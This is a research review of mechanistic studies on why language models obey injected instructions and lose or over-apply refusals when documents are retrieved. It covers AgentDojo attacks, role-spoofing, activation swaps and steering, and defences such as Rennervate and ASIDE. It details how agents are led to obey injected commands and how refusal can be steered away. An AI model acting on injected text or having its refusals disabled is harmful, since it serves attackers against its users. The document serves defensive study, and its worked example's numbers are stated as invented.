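Yu and colleagues tried to isolate the part of the state that represents a command's role. They kept a command fixed, such as a request for a sum, and varied whether the user asked the model to carry it out or to summarise a note containing it. Half of the prompts put the command in quotation marks. The probes still reached an AUROC of about 0.92 when the researchers reversed the link between role and formatting, while a classifier given only features such as length, punctuation and position scored 0.508, close to chance.

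These controls rule out formatting as the explanation, but the wording around the command still differed, so the probe may partly have detected whether the user wanted an action or a summary. That distinction is relevant to authority, but it isn't the same as recognising which text came from a tool, since every prompt in this test was a user message. The distinction therefore differs from what Ye and colleagues mean by role in their theory of role confusion.

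For the causal test, the researchers used 100 pairs of ordinary requests. One request in each pair called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator, and the model had to name the right tool. They took the state at the last token before the answer from one run, the donor, and transferred part of it to the other, the recipient:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

The vector h is the recipient's original state, and h_donor − h is everything that differs between the two runs at that point. P keeps only the part of this difference that lies along the role direction d, which has length one, so that P(v) = (v·d)d. Adding this part to h gives the recipient the donor's coordinate along d and leaves the rest of its state alone. As a control, the researchers transferred the remainder instead:

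h′ = h + (h_donor − h) − P(h_donor − h)

Suppose h = (1, 2, 3), h_donor = (6, 1, 3) and d = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The recipient's coordinate along d is 3 and the donor's is 6. The first patch adds 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) and gives (2.8, 2, 5.4), whose coordinate is 6. The second gives (4.2, 1, 0.6), whose coordinate is still 3.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the percentage of tool choices that changed was:

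| Layer | Whole state | Role direction only | Remainder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 100 | 82 | 4 |
| 20 | 100 | 96 | 6 |
| 22 | 100 | 98 | 7 |

One coordinate accounted for most of the effect at layers 18 to 22, and no patch at layer 16 or earlier changed a choice. This is the clearest demonstration in either study that a direction can be readable at one depth but affect choices only at another.

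The result is also puzzling because both requests in a pair were legitimate and came from the user, so they should have had the same role. If d represented only role, the donor and recipient would hardly differ along it, and transferring that coordinate should do almost nothing. So d must also capture something about which tool the model is about to choose. Perhaps the role prompts contrasted preparing to act with preparing to summarise, and preparing to act includes selecting a tool. Yu and colleagues say that the test measures sensitivity along the direction and doesn't compare runs that differ only in role.

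*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates that patching part of a state can also mislead by activating a dormant pathway, which could influence the output but doesn't in normal runs. One warning sign is that patching a part has a larger effect than patching the whole. In an example that *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) takes from the earlier paper, patching a single direction lowered the score for the tested behaviour by 46.7%, while patching the entire feed-forward block that contained the direction did not lower the score.

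The tool-choice results don't show this sign. At layer 18, the role part shifted the difference between the two tools' scores by 28.51, and the remainder shifted it by 5.23. These shifts add up to 33.74, close to the 34.42 for the whole state. This makes a dormant pathway less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Swapping states in attacked agents

Naming a tool is much simpler than resisting an attack, so Yu and colleagues also used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a standard test of agents under prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. An agent has 97 realistic tasks, such as paying a bill, and the tools to do them. Some of the emails, pages and files the agent reads contain commands from an attacker. Pairing tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases.

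After each run, program code checks what happened in the simulated setting, such as whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an effective injection might fool it too. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

Yu and colleagues paired runs from the Slack setting that had the same user task and the same form of tool output, but where the agent obeyed the injected instruction in one run and ignored it in the other. They then swapped the states at layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B, at the last token before the agent's next action. The attack succeeded in 65.4% of the previously resistant runs when they received a state from an obedient run, compared with about 6% when the replacement was random. The reverse swap reduced the attack's success rate in the previously obedient runs to 15.2%.

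Wen and colleagues found no such effect in agents. On AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, they replaced Mistral-7B's state with an average over resistant runs, which did no better than a random vector at any layer. They used a different model and had only ten successful AgentDojo attacks, but the difference in donor state may matter most. A state from a matched run carries the specific next action, which an average over many tasks blurs. A successful swap therefore shows that the state before an action can determine the outcome, but not that the important part of that state concerns role.

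The position of an edit also mattered. In 96 attacked runs, Yu and colleagues pushed Qwen's layer-20 activations away from a direction linked to attacks, and compared how readable the role was at each position with how well the edit worked there.

| Position edited | Probe AUROC | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% |
| Last token before the action | 0.972 | 31.3% |
| Injected instruction | 0.842 | 28.1% |
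| Random token | 0.504 | 83.3% |

The edit worked about equally well at the two useful positions, with a difference of only three runs, even though the role was much easier to read at the last token. The result for the injected instruction also shows that an edit can work at a position other than the last token. Wen and colleagues' layer sweep could not have revealed this.

Edits at the last token were less effective in longer runs. Moving the edit from layer 20 to layer 24 raised attack success from 31.3% to 54.2% overall, and from 38.6% to 84.1% in runs with three or more steps. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 lowered the overall rate to 32.3%. The tool output stays in the context, so the agent can read the command again at each step. Editing at a later layer also leaves fewer layers in which subsequent tokens can pick up the change, which may be why layer 24 did worse.

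### Edits that work in only one setting

An edit that works against injected instructions in Slack messages mostly doesn't help with emails or stored memories, which suggests that models have no single general mechanism for obeying such instructions. A direction from Slack runs that helped there did almost nothing in the office workspace, where attack success went from 31.2% to 30.5%. A workspace direction lowered attack success on Slack by only 2.4 points. Yu and colleagues also found that a direction for tool outputs had little effect on commands planted in an agent's long-term memory, although a direction from memory examples cut the success rate of those attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%.

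The role remained readable across settings. In a test with three of these channels, removing information about which channel the text came from lowered the role probe's AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.958.

The Slack and workspace directions may have transferred poorly because they came from comparing obedient with resistant runs. An obedient agent in Slack is often about to send a message, while one in the workspace may be about to send an email or change a calendar, so each direction could include the action typical of its setting. Within their own setting, the directions kept 70 to 75% of the reduction on unfamiliar kinds of attack, so they hadn't merely picked up the wording of particular attacks.

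### Readable signals that don't control behaviour

The same gap appears in much larger models. Dong and colleagues tested eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on tasks, attacks and agent instructions absent from the training data. The probe scored 0.999 even on attacks that an automated search had rewritten until they succeeded against Qwen3-8B, so the model obeyed commands that were almost perfectly detectable in its activations.

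To find out what these signals represented, the researchers had each model choose between paired statements at the start of its reasoning and checked which choices tracked the probe's score. In the three models where attacks succeeded least often, Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the choice that tracked the score best was about how injected instructions influenced the model's own planned response. In the others, it was usually about the input, such as a tool result containing a directive. Attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against the first group and 13.6% against the second. Dong and colleagues suggest that a signal protects a model better when it is linked to planning, but the comparison can't establish this because it covers only eight models, which also differ in size and training.

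Other tasks show a similar pattern, in which probes can detect relevant information in a model's activations but editing those activations often fails to change its behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe on an agent's last reasoning tokens predicted how decisively it would choose an action, with a correlation of 0.77. Steering towards a particular action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the entire state of up to 12 tokens succeeded in 20.8%. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but one editing method corrected only 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed and made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Another method, based on sparse autoencoders, corrected none of the missed hazards.

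These failures may depend on the kind of edit. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found two kinds of agreement that were easy to tell apart but hard to steer separately. It leaves open whether edits to individual attention heads would succeed where edits to the residual stream did not.

### Trained refusals

Neither layer-by-layer study measured trained refusals. Wen and colleagues' models declined requests because a system prompt limited them to one company's products, and many of those requests would have been acceptable elsewhere. Yu and colleagues measured tool choices and whether agents carried out an attacker's goal. Joad and colleagues found that safety refusals and other refusals can have quite different directions, so the late layers in the first two studies may not be the ones that matter when a model stops refusing a harmful question.

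Existing patching studies of trained refusals use prompts without retrieved documents. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) replaces the model's state at one layer on a harmful prompt with its state on a harmless prompt, then measures how much this changes the difference in score between the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) varies the token position as well as the layer. It found that the model most actively builds a refusal at the token immediately after the harmful phrase. An experiment that edits only the last token of the prompt could miss this stage.

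If that location is right, the order of the documents and the request matters. Documents before the request could interfere with the refusal signal while the model is building it. A page that an agent fetches after the request would have to prevent an existing refusal signal from reaching the answer.

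## What repairs based on internal signals achieve

One way to test an explanation is to try a repair based on it. If a long context weakens refusals by diluting the model's attention to the request, increasing that attention should restore them. Similarly, if models obey a web page because they mistake its text for the user's, clearly marking the page as data should stop them from obeying it. The repair also has to leave ordinary use intact, since a model that refused everything would also pass these tests.

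Adaptive attackers, who know about a defence and change their text to get around it, are a harder test for a repair. They should defeat a repair that only recognises familiar attacks, but not one that corrects the model's mistake about the source of a command.

### Harmless questions, harmful documents

In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem studied the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a harmless question because of the retrieved text. Their benchmark, RagRefuse, has 2,970 prompts, 495 of them for testing. Each prompt combines a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven retrieved passages, arranged in one of 15 patterns that range from all harmless to all harmful. The questions cover cybersecurity, chemistry, finance, law, medicine and a mixed category. In one example, a user asks how clinicians evaluate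 chest pain, and one of the passages is about a fake medical certificate.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Harmless passages alone had little effect on Llama, but including a harmful one roughly doubled its refusal rate. Going from three passages to seven in the same kind of arrangement led to about 20 to 25% more refusals. Llama refused most often on chemistry and least often on cybersecurity and the mixed category.

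Some of these refusals may have been unrelated to safety. The prompt restricted the models to information in the passages, and harmful passages are unlikely to answer a harmless question. The automated judge also counted a response as an indirect refusal if the model said that the question couldn't be answered and offered something else. A model that correctly reported a gap in its documents could therefore have raised the refusal rate.

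### Steering away from needless refusals

To reduce these refusals, Maskey and colleagues recorded a model's activations at one layer while it wrote its responses. They scaled each token's vector to length one and averaged over the tokens, which gave one vector per prompt. They then computed

v = (mean for answered questions with harmless passages) − (mean for refused harmless questions with some harmful passages)

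x′ = x + αv

and applied the second formula to every token the model generated. They chose the layer and the strength α by trying different values on harmless questions from the test set and keeping the combination that produced the most direct answers.

Steering reduced needless refusals from 53.4% to 4.3% in Llama and from 4.7% to zero in Qwen. According to the abstract, it also preserves legitimate refusals, but the paper doesn't report how often the steered models refuse harmful questions. The researchers collected a set of harmful questions, but it doesn't appear in the formula for v, and they didn't use it to choose the settings.

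This gap is serious because v may be little more than the refusal direction with its sign reversed. The two averages behind v come from text in which the model answers and text in which it refuses. Arditi and colleagues' ablation, which disables refusal altogether, would probably also do well on a test of harmless questions.

It is also unclear how much the method harms ordinary use. The judge counted any direct attempt as an answer, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant, so a model would have appeared to improve if it started guessing instead of reporting gaps in its documents. Maskey and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, and they warn that the method may not work on prompts designed to defeat it.

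### What the opposite failure rules out

Even with these doubts, RagRefuse suggests that retrieved text can raise refusal as well as lower it. Unsafe documents made Llama-3-8B far more likely to answer harmful questions unsafely in An and colleagues' tests, but harmful passages in RagRefuse made a closely related model refuse harmless questions. An explanation has to account for similar text having opposite effects depending on the question.

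Length alone can't do this, since harmless passages also add length but had little effect on Llama's refusals. Dilution would fit better if it depended on the share of harmful text, because ordinary documents make a harmful question a smaller part of the input, while harmful documents add to the harmful part.

The view that documents activate stored knowledge doesn't predict refusals of harmless questions unless it also assumes, for example, that the model refuses because the activated knowledge is dangerous. Role confusion could produce these refusals if the model mistook a harmful passage for the user's request, but the passages in RagRefuse are mostly step-by-step answers and don't read like requests.

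The suppression view is incomplete without a reason why the model refuses in one case but not in the other. An instruction to answer from the documents can't be enough on its own to suppress refusal, because the prompts in both studies contained one.

### Deleting the text that draws attention

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a defence that removes injected instructions from retrieved text. While the model generates the first 32 tokens of its answer, the system records how much attention each head gives to every token of the retrieved text. A small classifier uses these attention values to predict whether each token belongs to an injected instruction. The system then deletes the flagged tokens and keeps the rest of the document.

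On five older models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced attack success from 61–86% to at most 0.2%. An automated judge preferred answers based on the cleaned text to those based on the original, unattacked text 44–47% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. On task combinations absent from the training data, that figure ranged from 2% to 54%. The worst results were for grammar correction, where one wrongly deleted word can spoil the answer. False alarms on clean text also rose, from at most 2.4% on familiar data to as much as 21.5% on unfamiliar tasks.

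Rennervate stopped most adaptive attacks in testing. When another language model rewrote the injected text after each failure, attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time without the defence and at most 19% with it. On Llama-2-7B, Zhong and colleagues also tested an attacker who could use the gradients of the whole system to optimise the text against the detector, and those attacks succeeded 0 to 5% of the time.

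These results show that attention is a good way to find injected commands. They don't show that attention makes the model obey them, because deleting a command stops the model from following it whatever the mechanism. Chen and colleagues came closer to a causal test when they sharpened attention in safety classifiers, because they changed the attention without changing the text. Deletion also can't help when the question is harmful but the documents are ordinary, because there is no command to remove.

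### Marking data in the embeddings

Another approach changes the model's input layer. A standard model turns a token into the same vector, called its embedding, wherever the token came from. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) states formally that nothing in the embedding therefore distinguishes trusted text from untrusted text. Role tags only partly make up for this. Ye and colleagues found that a tag's influence fades as the model processes the text after it.

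Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave every data token a mark of its own. They split its embedding into pairs of numbers and rotated each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

A word represented by the pair (3, 1) in an instruction is represented by (−1, 3) in a document. The two vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, so the model can distinguish them from the first layer. The surrounding software determines which text is marked as data, so nothing written inside a document can change that marking.

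The researchers compared this design with a standard model that used special markers and a written explanation of which text was data, and with an earlier design, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which adds the same learned vector to every token with a given role. All three received the same fine-tuning on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

The researchers measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt. A model scored well if it followed the instruction only when it appeared in the instruction part. Rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the standard design, depending on the model. The table shows average attack success on four standard tests of injected instructions.

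| Test | Standard design | Rotated data |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attack types | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attack types | 45% | 36% |

The models remained about as useful as before, except that Mistral-7B did worse on one of the two usefulness measures. The attack figures come from fixed benchmarks, so they don't show how the design would fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

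The role-confusion explanation predicts an improvement like this, but many attacks still succeeded even though each token's source was unambiguous. Either confusion about the source isn't the only cause, or the fine-tuning didn't teach the models to use the mark reliably. The second possibility is plausible because ISE also marks every data token, yet it improved attack resistance by at most a point or two on average. Zverev and colleagues found that ISE's added vector separated instructions from data less well in the deeper layers than rotation did.

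### Comparing the perceived role with the true one

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, provide evidence that some current models still confuse roles. They compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when text in a tool output impersonated the user with how often it did so when the user really asked. On office tasks from AgentDojo, the rates for Claude Opus 5 were 29.7% with impersonation and 28.6% with real requests, so it gave both kinds of request about the same authority. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 22.0% and 34.8%. No software filtered the tool output first, which made the attack easier.

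Edelman and colleagues also qualify Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style. They found that models use both style and the apparent structure of a conversation, in proportions that vary by model. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist impersonation through content did not protect it against misleading structure. Several designs that add role information to the embeddings, including ISE, have not been tested against that kind of attack in published work.

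Their defence uses probes to read which role the model has assigned to each stretch of text, and raises an alarm if that role differs from the true one, which the software knows. The researchers trained the probes on conversations made of random tokens, so the probes couldn't have learned the wording of particular attacks. They report that the defence separates clean from attacked examples almost perfectly, with fewer false alarms on harmless data than earlier methods.

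This repair uses the model's perceived role, the signal at issue in role confusion, so its success is more informative than Rennervate's. But it detects the model's mistake without correcting it, which shows only that the mistake accompanies the attack. A causal test would have to change the perceived role and check whether the model stopped obeying.

### A probe that triggers a warning

Dong and colleagues also used the probes they had trained to detect injected commands to trigger a defence. Just before the model replies, the probe estimates the probability that the latest tool result contains an injection. If the probability is above 0.5, the system inserts a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the model's reasoning, and keeps doing so for the next three turns.

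The researchers tested this on some of the hardest AgentDojo settings and compared it with inserting the passage at every turn. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, after the slash, the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No defence | Passage at every turn | Passage when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 65.6 | 3.6 / 54.3 | 2.9 / 69.1 |
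| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 / 50.7 | 2.3 / 29.2 | 3.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 / 93.8 | 2.7 / 82.6 | 3.0 / 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 92.4 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 89.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0 / 70.6 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 7.0 / 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 / 91.4 | 0.0 / 91.1 | 0.0 / 91.8 |

Dong and colleagues see this as evidence of a gap between knowledge and action, where the model detects the injection but doesn't act on it until it makes the connection in its reasoning. They also found the signal in two base models, before any chat training, which suggests that later training doesn't teach models to use it.

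The support is weaker than it looks, because the last two columns show that inserting the passage at every turn, without consulting the probe, stopped about as many attacks. The protection therefore comes from the passage, and the probe keeps the passage out of ordinary tasks. The passage may help the model use what it had already registered, or it may just be a new instruction to ignore commands in tool results.

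The probe may also be detecting something other than injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, followed Dong and colleagues' training method on six open models. In the usual evaluation, the cases without an injection come from other points in the attacked conversations. Seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text were enough to distinguish these cases from injections with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without using the model's activations.

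When Kale and Vishwanath removed the injection and tested the probes at the same point in the same task, the typical probe still flagged an attack 80% of the time. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. The probes did detect something beyond the task context and formatting, since they ranked real attacks above the matching clean cases with an AUROC of 0.87.

Adding matched harmless cases to the training data and using a different classifier reduced the two false alarm rates to 17% and 11%. The new probes flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications that weren't in the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the new probes flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the original probes.

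So a defence can work well even when its trigger responds partly to the wrong thing. Adaptive attackers might expose this weakness, but neither study tested attacks optimised against its probes.

The direct edits to activations that Yu and colleagues used against ordinary attacks on AgentDojo did not protect Llama-3.1-8B from adaptive attacks, which succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edits and 27.4% with them.

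## Experiments that would separate the explanations

A defence can stop attacks without showing why the model failed, and most experiments on lost refusals tested one explanation at a time. To separate the explanations, a study needs prompts for which they predict different results. They disagree on these points:

- whether the model still registers a request as harmful when documents are in the context
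- whether it treats a document as data or as something with the authority of an instruction
- whether refusals are lost because of the documents' subject or because of their length
- whether harmful questions with documents and injected instructions fail through the same mechanism

The disagreement about harm is the easiest to misjudge, because a harmful answer looks the same whether or not the model recognized the harm. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) make this point in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* about models that comply to please a user. They treat the claim that such a model recognizes the harm as a hypothesis until someone measures harm recognition independently.

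Some of the explanations are compatible, because suppression describes where refusal fails in the network, and activated knowledge and dilution describe possible causes of that failure. A useful study therefore has to vary the documents and measure several places in the network at once.

### A proposed study

The design below is a proposal. It needs an open model and about 200 harmful questions that the model usually refuses, each with a harmless counterpart on the same subject. The model would face every question with:

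- no documents
- random documents on harmless subjects
- on-topic documents that don't contain the answer
- documents that contain at least part of the answer

The three kinds of document would all be 200 tokens long in the first test and 2,000 in the second, so that researchers could vary length and content separately. RAG-Safety-Bench already has questions and documents of these kinds, though the documents aren't matched for length. Its answers come from Wikipedia, so the study wouldn't need new hazardous material.

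The instruction should be the same in every condition, including the one without documents. It should say that any documents may or may not help and that the model can use its own knowledge. Otherwise, many models would decline to answer because the random documents lack the answer. The judge should also count safety refusals separately from replies that report missing information.

Researchers would take three measurements on each prompt: the harmfulness signal at the last token of the request, the projection onto the refusal direction at the last token before the answer, and the role score of the documents. In a reasoning model, they should measure the refusal projection again at the end of the reasoning. The documents should always have tool tags, because if they were inside the user's turn, a high user score would be correct.

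A document about poison might raise the harmfulness signal of any question beside it, even a harmless one. The harmless counterparts correct for this:

retained signal = (harmful − harmless, with documents) / (harmful − harmless, without documents)

Each term is an average projection. A value of 1 means documents leave the gap between harmful and harmless questions unchanged, and 0 means they remove it. The same formula works for the refusal projection. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ more between risk categories than refusal directions do, so researchers should also calculate the harmfulness value separately for each category.

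The table shows what each explanation predicts when the documents come before the request.

| Explanation | Documents that reduce refusals | Harmfulness signal | Refusal projection | Role score of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activated knowledge | On-topic and answer-bearing, but not random | No clear prediction | Falls with on-topic documents | Stays with "tool" |
| Dilution by length | All kinds about equally, and more at 2,000 tokens | May fall as length grows | Falls as length grows | Stays with "tool" |
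| Role confusion | Those that read like the user's or the model's own text | No clear prediction | Falls as the role score shifts | Shifts to "user" or a model role |
| Suppressed refusal | No clear prediction | Stays high | Falls | No clear prediction |

If only the documents that contain the answer reduced refusals, none of the four explanations would fit well. A simpler explanation would be that models refuse less when someone else has already written the answer.

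### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the study produced the results below for documents of 2,000 tokens. All the numbers are invented.

| Measurement | No documents | Random | On-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals out of 200 | 180 | 174 | 130 |
| Harmfulness projection, harmful questions | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Harmfulness projection, harmless counterparts | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
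| Refusal projection, harmful questions | 6.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Refusal projection, harmless counterparts | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| User score of the documents | – | 4% | 5% |

With on-topic documents, the refusal rate falls from 90% to 65%. Random documents of the same length account for 3 points of this drop, which leaves 22 points for the subject. If 50 questions lost their refusal when on-topic documents replaced random ones and 6 gained one, the standard error of the 22-point difference would be

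√(56 − 44²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The retained harmfulness signal is (6.9 − 2.4) / (7.4 − 2.4) = 0.90, and the retained refusal projection is (3.2 − 1.2) / (6.0 − 1.0) = 0.40. In this example, the model still represents the harm, but much less of the refusal signal is present when the answer begins. The documents' user score barely changes, which is evidence against the model confusing the documents with the user's text. The researchers would also have to check the score for the model's own text.

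These results would favour the explanation that the documents' subject causes the suppression, but they wouldn't show whether it does so by activating stored knowledge or by drawing attention away from the request. Telling these apart requires interventions, some of which are much easier to interpret because of the order of the text.

### The order test

Under causal attention, documents placed after a request can't change its states. If the request ends at token *n*, then at every layer

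x_i (with documents) = x_i (without documents), for every i ≤ n

If the documents follow the request, any loss of refusal must arise at tokens after the request. Documents that come first can also change the model's internal states at the request's tokens.

Simply swapping the two would also change the distance between the request and the answer. The study could avoid this by starting with random documents on both sides of the request and replacing one side at a time:

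- random documents, request, random documents
- on-topic documents, request, random documents
- random documents, request, on-topic documents

The total length and the request's position are the same in all three arrangements. If on-topic documents remove as many refusals when placed after the request as when placed before it, a change in the model's internal states at the request's tokens isn't needed to explain the effect. If the documents remove refusals only when placed before the request, that change is probably part of the cause. A larger effect when they come after the request would suggest that the cause lies in the tokens near the answer, though text there might have more influence whatever its subject.

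The request's states are the same in the first and third arrangements, so a high harmfulness signal in those states would be uninformative. The researchers would need a harmfulness probe for later tokens, trained on cases in which the model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

Prompt order can greatly affect accuracy in other tasks. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options but 54.5% when it came after them, close to the accuracy with no passage. They attribute the gap to causal attention, which prevents tokens in the options from attending to a passage that comes later.

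The interventions support this explanation. When the passage came first, preventing the options from attending to it lowered accuracy to 42.5%. When the passage came last, replacing the options' states with those from the passage-first order raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points.

Ok and Lee also argue that unfamiliarity with the order isn't the cause, partly because the gap was nearly the same in chat models and their base versions. This comparison is weak because both versions share the same pretraining, which could have made one order more familiar. The attention-blocking experiment is more convincing because it changed the information flow without changing the order.

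### Measuring what the request contributes

The order test also makes it easier to test dilution. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses a form of patching that isolates what one group of tokens sends to the final token through attention. Applied to a request, the method would first compute

c = sum over all heads and request tokens of (attention weight × value vector)

where the value vector is the information that a head takes from a token. The method then changes the attention output *o* in the run with documents:

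o′ = o − c(with documents) + c(without documents)

In general, this edit can't distinguish a change in attention from a change in the information at the attended tokens. But if the request comes before the documents, its value vectors are the same in both runs, so any difference in *c* must come from the attention weights. If the edit restored refusals, that would be good evidence that the request had lost influence through attention. Within a head, pure dilution would reduce the weights of all the request's tokens by the same factor, while competition from on-topic text could change their relative sizes.

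If the edit changed nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because information can still reach the answer position through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and blocked the answer position from attending directly to the question. This lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532 when the question came last but had no effect when it came first, because the tokens between the question and the answer had already picked up the question's content and could pass it on. Retrieved documents might pass on a harmful request in the same way, so researchers should also test what information moves from the request to the document tokens.

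### Patching in both directions

Patching between runs with and without documents can locate the loss more precisely. The two inputs have different lengths, but the request and the template tokens before the answer are the same text, so researchers can match those. They would make two kinds of replacement:

- put a state from the no-retrieval run into the run with documents, and check whether refusal returns
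- put a state from the run with documents into the no-retrieval run, and check whether refusal disappears

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes parts of a network as AND and OR gates, which helps show why experiments need to both restore and remove signals. Suppose refusal depends on signals A and B, and retrieved documents weaken both. If refusal needs both signals, restoring A alone won't bring it back, but removing A from the no-retrieval run stops it. If either signal is enough, restoring A brings refusal back, but removing A has no effect because B is still present. An experiment that only restores or only removes signals could therefore miss A's role.

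When the documents come before the request, restoring the request's states tests whether changes to those states caused the loss of refusal. When the request comes first, the same edit should have no effect, so it is a good way to check the software.

Restoring the state just before the answer tests for a later failure, but in the last layers this may only transfer the first word of a refusal. A more specific edit would restore only the missing part along the harmfulness or refusal direction. Applying the same edit to the harmless counterparts would check whether it forces refusals regardless of harm. Researchers should also take states from runs with random documents of equal length, because a state from a shorter prompt could have an effect unrelated to refusal.

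### Do the two failures share a mechanism?

To compare the two failures, the study could add harmless questions whose documents contain a harmless injected instruction, such as a request to answer in rhyme. Researchers would then test two edits, one developed for each failure, on both failures. One edit would shift the document's role score towards "tool", and the other would restore the refusal signal before the answer.

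If the role edit stops the rhyming and also restores refusals of harmful questions, the two failures probably share a mechanism. If each edit works only on the failure it was developed for, the mechanisms are more likely to be separate. The refusal edit might stop the rhyming by making the model decline everything, so an injected-instruction test should count as a success only if the model still answers the user's question.

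A failed transfer would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because an edit can be too specific to its setting to reveal a shared mechanism. Yu and colleagues found that edits often failed to transfer even between injected instructions in different applications.

### Probes, patches and sparse autoencoders

A harmfulness probe trained only on questions without documents might learn to respond to short prompts and then give low scores whenever documents are present. Its training data should therefore include every document condition, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions in each. Researchers can also test the probe on data that reverses the link between formatting and label. They can then retrain it with shuffled labels, which should reduce its accuracy to chance.

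Researchers can also test whether a result from controlled prompts predicts real behaviour without retraining. Yu and colleagues used a role direction from such prompts to separate 96 AgentDojo runs in which an attack succeeded from 96 in which it failed. The AUROC was near chance at layers 4 and 8 but reached 0.835 at layer 24. This links the direction to the outcome but doesn't show that the direction caused it.

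Linear probes also miss information that isn't encoded along a direction. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their role probes assume role information is encoded this way, and they tested only four models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. So an unchanged role score in the proposed study would be some evidence against role confusion but wouldn't rule it out.

Patching has a different weakness, which is that copying an internal state from a prompt without documents into a prompt with them can create a combination that no real input would produce. Researchers can compare the edited states with natural ones and test whether other edits of equal size have the same effect. Even if an edit passes both checks, it doesn't show that the model normally works that way.

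Sparse autoencoders can miss features, and editing a feature with a convincing label can also have an effect that has little to do with the label. Wang, Zou and Wu identified a feature associated with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in each of three Qwen3.5 models. They then trained the models on sycophantic answers while artificially adding the feature, so that training would not have to change the weights as much to produce the behaviour.

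In the largest model, this reduced sycophancy by 62.0% compared with ordinary training, but raised refusals of direct harmful requests by only 2.1%. Adding random features could raise refusals just as much, so without that control, the researchers might have attributed the small gain to lower sycophancy. A retrieval study that edits a "harmful request" feature needs the same control.

### Attribution graphs

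An attribution graph is meant to show the steps between a particular prompt and the next token. The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, works like this:

1. Researchers train a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using features that are mostly inactive at any one time.
2. They run the prompt and hold the attention weights at the values from that run. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and an error term.
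3. They draw each contribution as an arrow, with a strength equal to the source feature's activation multiplied by its connection weight.
4. They remove the weakest parts of the graph, then change some features in the original model to check whether the predicted effects occur.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found evidence of a general feature for harmful requests that forms during fine-tuning and combines features for specific kinds of harm learned in pretraining. In one case where the model had begun a harmful answer, pressure to finish a grammatical sentence seemed to delay its refusal. If retrieved documents act on a similar structure, they could weaken the specific features, the general one or its link to refusal. The paper's refusal examples didn't involve retrieved documents, so they can't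 show which of these happens.

Standard attribution graphs are poorly suited to testing two of the competing explanations. They hold attention fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to them, which is the central question for dilution. They also show only active features by default, but if documents suppress refusal, the important feature may be a refusal feature that stays inactive. Ameisen and colleagues address this by comparing pairs of prompts and focusing on features active in at least one of the two, including those inactive in the other. Prompts with and without documents would make natural pairs.

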